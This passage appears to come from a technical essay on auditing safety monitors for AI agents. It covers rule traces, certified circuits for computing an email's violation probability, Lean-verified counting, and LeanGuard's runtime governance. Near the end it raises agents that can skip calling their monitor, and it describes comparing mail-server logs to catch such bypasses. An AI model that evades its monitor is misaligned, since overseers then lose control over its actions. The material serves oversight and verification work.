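A company can plant errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* tests an automated check with 120 altered rules, each granting broader access than its source sentence allows, such as access to a whole patient record instead of one field. It also includes 610 unaltered rules to measure false alarms. The same test would work for human reviewers.

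Concrete cases are probably easier to review than formulas. When a Cedar policy fails a check, the software can often produce a specific request that the policy handles wrongly, such as a manager's request to issue a payment at midnight. A compliance officer who can't read Cedar can still say whether that request should be allowed.

### Reading the rules and judging the facts

The email's trace shows where 0.46 came from. Confidential files account for 0.40, and files that contain credentials without being confidential add 0.06. An auditor who thinks the credentials rule shouldn't have applied can remove it and get 0.40. Each rule corresponds to a sentence in the written policy.

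An auditor can't check a learned weight by reading the policy. A weight of 1.7 doesn't correspond to any sentence in the policy, and its effect depends on the other rules in the network. To check whether it should have been 1.2, an auditor would need the training data and would have to repeat the training.

Software can also inspect explicit rules more reliably than a language model can inspect code or prompts. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, automatic checks of explicit rules found every structural fault the researchers had planted. When language models reviewed code and prompts with 64 rules, including one that could never apply, they found that rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases.

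In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) build a policy tree that links each rule to its source document, and then turn the tree into prompts for a classifier. From the links alone, an auditor can find the paragraph that corresponds to a verdict but can't prove that the classifier applied it.

Even when a trace has explicit rules, an auditor can follow it only as far as the neural scores. PL-Guard's traces, for example, show that a low score for "the request is harmful" led to a verdict, but not why the score was low. SCOPE's policy programs are readable Python, but Mazza and Levi describe them as combining narrow decisions by neural models. Narrow questions make it easier to find which answer was wrong, but the auditor still can't tell why the model gave it. A model's own explanation is weak evidence because it is more output from the same model and may not describe how the model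 produced the score.

The auditor can open the file and see whether it contains a password, but one file can't show whether 0.6 was well calibrated. To check calibration, the auditor can use the log to find other files with similar scores and have people label them. The auditor can also change the file and run the model again. If removing a client's name lowers the score for "confidential" from 0.8 to 0.2, the name was important to the score, but this doesn't show whether it should have been.

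### Proving that the calculation is correct

An auditor can check the email's probability of 0.46 with a calculator. A circuit with a million nodes is harder to check because the compiler that produces it is complicated, and a bug could leave some violations out of the circuit. Running the same compiler again would probably repeat the mistake.

A checker has to show that the circuit and the original formula are true for exactly the same combinations of facts. Capelli (2019), in *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems*, explains that for the type of circuit that common compilers produce, a program can quickly confirm that every combination the circuit counts satisfies the formula. Confirming that the circuit includes every combination that satisfies the formula is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. No known method does that quickly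 for every formula, so the checker needs extra information, called a certificate.

Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, developed a format for such certificates. The email policy's formula has two conditions, "external" and "confidential or credentials", and both must hold. Its certificate would have three parts:

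1. *The circuit.* Node A is "not confidential, and credentials". Node B is "confidential, or A". The root is "external, and B".
2. *A proof that every violation makes the root true.* If the file is confidential, B is true. If it isn't, the second condition requires credentials, so A is true and therefore B is too. The recipient is external, so the root is true.
3. *A proof that nothing else makes the root true.* If the recipient is internal, the root is false. If the file is neither confidential nor contains credentials, A and B are false, and so is the root.

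The checker verifies each step of both proofs. It also confirms that the circuit is decomposable and deterministic, so a second program can safely multiply and add the probabilities. That program uses exact decimal arithmetic, so its result, 0.46, has no rounding error.

The auditor doesn't have to trust the compiler or the program that writes the proofs, because the checker rejects invalid certificates. Bryant and colleagues also wrote a version of the checker and the program that does the calculation in Lean, and proved both correct. The auditor still has to trust Lean and the way it turns programs into machine code, and has to trust that the checker read the right formula. The auditor can confirm that the formula is right by printing it and comparing it with the original.

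Proving the checker correct is worthwhile because checkers have bugs. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier checking system could accept a circuit for the wrong formula. In their example, the correct formula is true for six of the eight combinations of truth values, and the wrong one is true for four. If every fact had a probability of 0.5, a monitor would report a certified probability of 0.50 instead of 0.75.

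Certificates add substantial overhead. Bryant and colleagues used 180 formulas from a 2022 model-counting competition. The compiler D4 finished 123 within its time limit, and they could fully verify 111. Writing and checking the certificate typically took 12.5 times as long as compiling the formula, and up to 177 times as long. Some proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes.

A monitor needs a new certificate only when the policy changes, because the same circuit works for every email. Most policies are also much smaller than competition problems. A certificate is more likely to confirm a result than to expose an error, since Bryant and colleagues ran D4 thousands of times and never saw a wrong result.

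For seven of the remaining formulas, they could prove only that every combination the circuit counts satisfies the formula. For a violation circuit, this guarantees that the computed probability isn't too high, but a safety monitor has more use for a guarantee that it isn't too low. A developer could instead compile the formula for permitted actions. The computed probability that an action is permitted then can't be too high, so subtracting it from 1 gives an upper bound on the violation probability.

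### Turning the certificate into a theorem

The proved checker returns a number for a formula in a file. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) presents a tool, dated October 2026, that turns the same kind of certificate into a Lean theorem. The theorem states that a given formula has exactly N solutions, and other proofs can use it. For the email policy, it would state that three of the eight combinations are violations.

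The user has to supply an encoding lemma, a proof that the formula's solutions correspond one to one to the things the user wants to count. An auditor would value this proof because a certificate starts from a logical formula, while the company's policy may be a ProbLog program. If the conversion from rules to formula went wrong, for instance while removing a loop, the certificate would still be valid, but for the wrong formula. The lemma takes a lot of work to write. In two of Fichte and Szeider's mathematical examples, the formula's definition and the lemma together took 499 lines of Lean for one and 983 for the other.

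Fichte and Szeider proved the counts for 96 of the 180 competition formulas, and for 104 with a longer time limit. The checks took about a quarter of the time that Bryant and colleagues' formally verified checker needed. In a test with more than twelve million generated and deliberately altered certificates, the tool accepted only those with the correct count.

They also found that the faster, unproved checker, which Bryant and colleagues had used for their 111 verified formulas, gave a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. A fault in its exact arithmetic caused the errors, and changing one line fixed it. One count was off by only about 4 parts in 100 trillion, which would not change a monitor's decision. The proved checker was right every time, although its proof had relied on two unproved lemmas in a software library. Fichte and Szeider removed that dependence.

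Count-catcher doesn't yet support weighted counts, so it can't directly prove that the email's violation probability is 0.46. An auditor could use ordinary counts instead by replacing each fact with ten equally likely cases. The recipient is external in 5 of its ten cases, the file is confidential in 8, and it contains credentials in 6. Of the 1,000 combinations, 5 × (8 × 10 + 2 × 6) = 460 are violations. But the probabilities are then part of the formula, so each email would need its own certificate. Producing one might be acceptable for a disputed verdict, but not for every email.

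No certificate covers the independence assumption. If credentials are more common in confidential files, the correct violation probability may be 0.42, but the proof that the circuit gives 0.46 is still valid.

### Did the monitor's decision take effect?

Establishing that the monitor controlled what happened is harder than comparing 0.46 with a threshold of 0.1. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes between an agent that can choose whether to call the monitor and a system in which every action must pass through it. An auditor can compare the monitor's log with the mail server's to find emails that were sent without passing through the monitor.

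LeanGuard makes such comparisons easier because it records each permitted call before the tool runs and adds the outcome afterwards. If the connection fails in between, the log shows that the outcome is unknown, and the monitor doesn't automatically repeat the action.

LeanGuard has no probability or threshold to audit. It allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies, and every check ran without an error. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program makes this decision correctly for every possible history of events. Lean checks the proofs once, when a developer builds the policy, so individual tool calls don't need new proofs. An auditor could not ask for stronger evidence that the calculation and the decision are correct.

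The proof assumes the facts are correct. Most come from a database, but deciding whether the customer has confirmed the action can require interpretation. LeanGuard's design uses a trusted screen to collect the confirmation. In the experiments, a language model simulated that screen, and its confirmations were sometimes wrong. The rules treated a confirmation as either present or absent, so a doubtful one counted as much as a clear one. The email monitor's log would at least show a probability, such as 0.6, for a doubtful fact.
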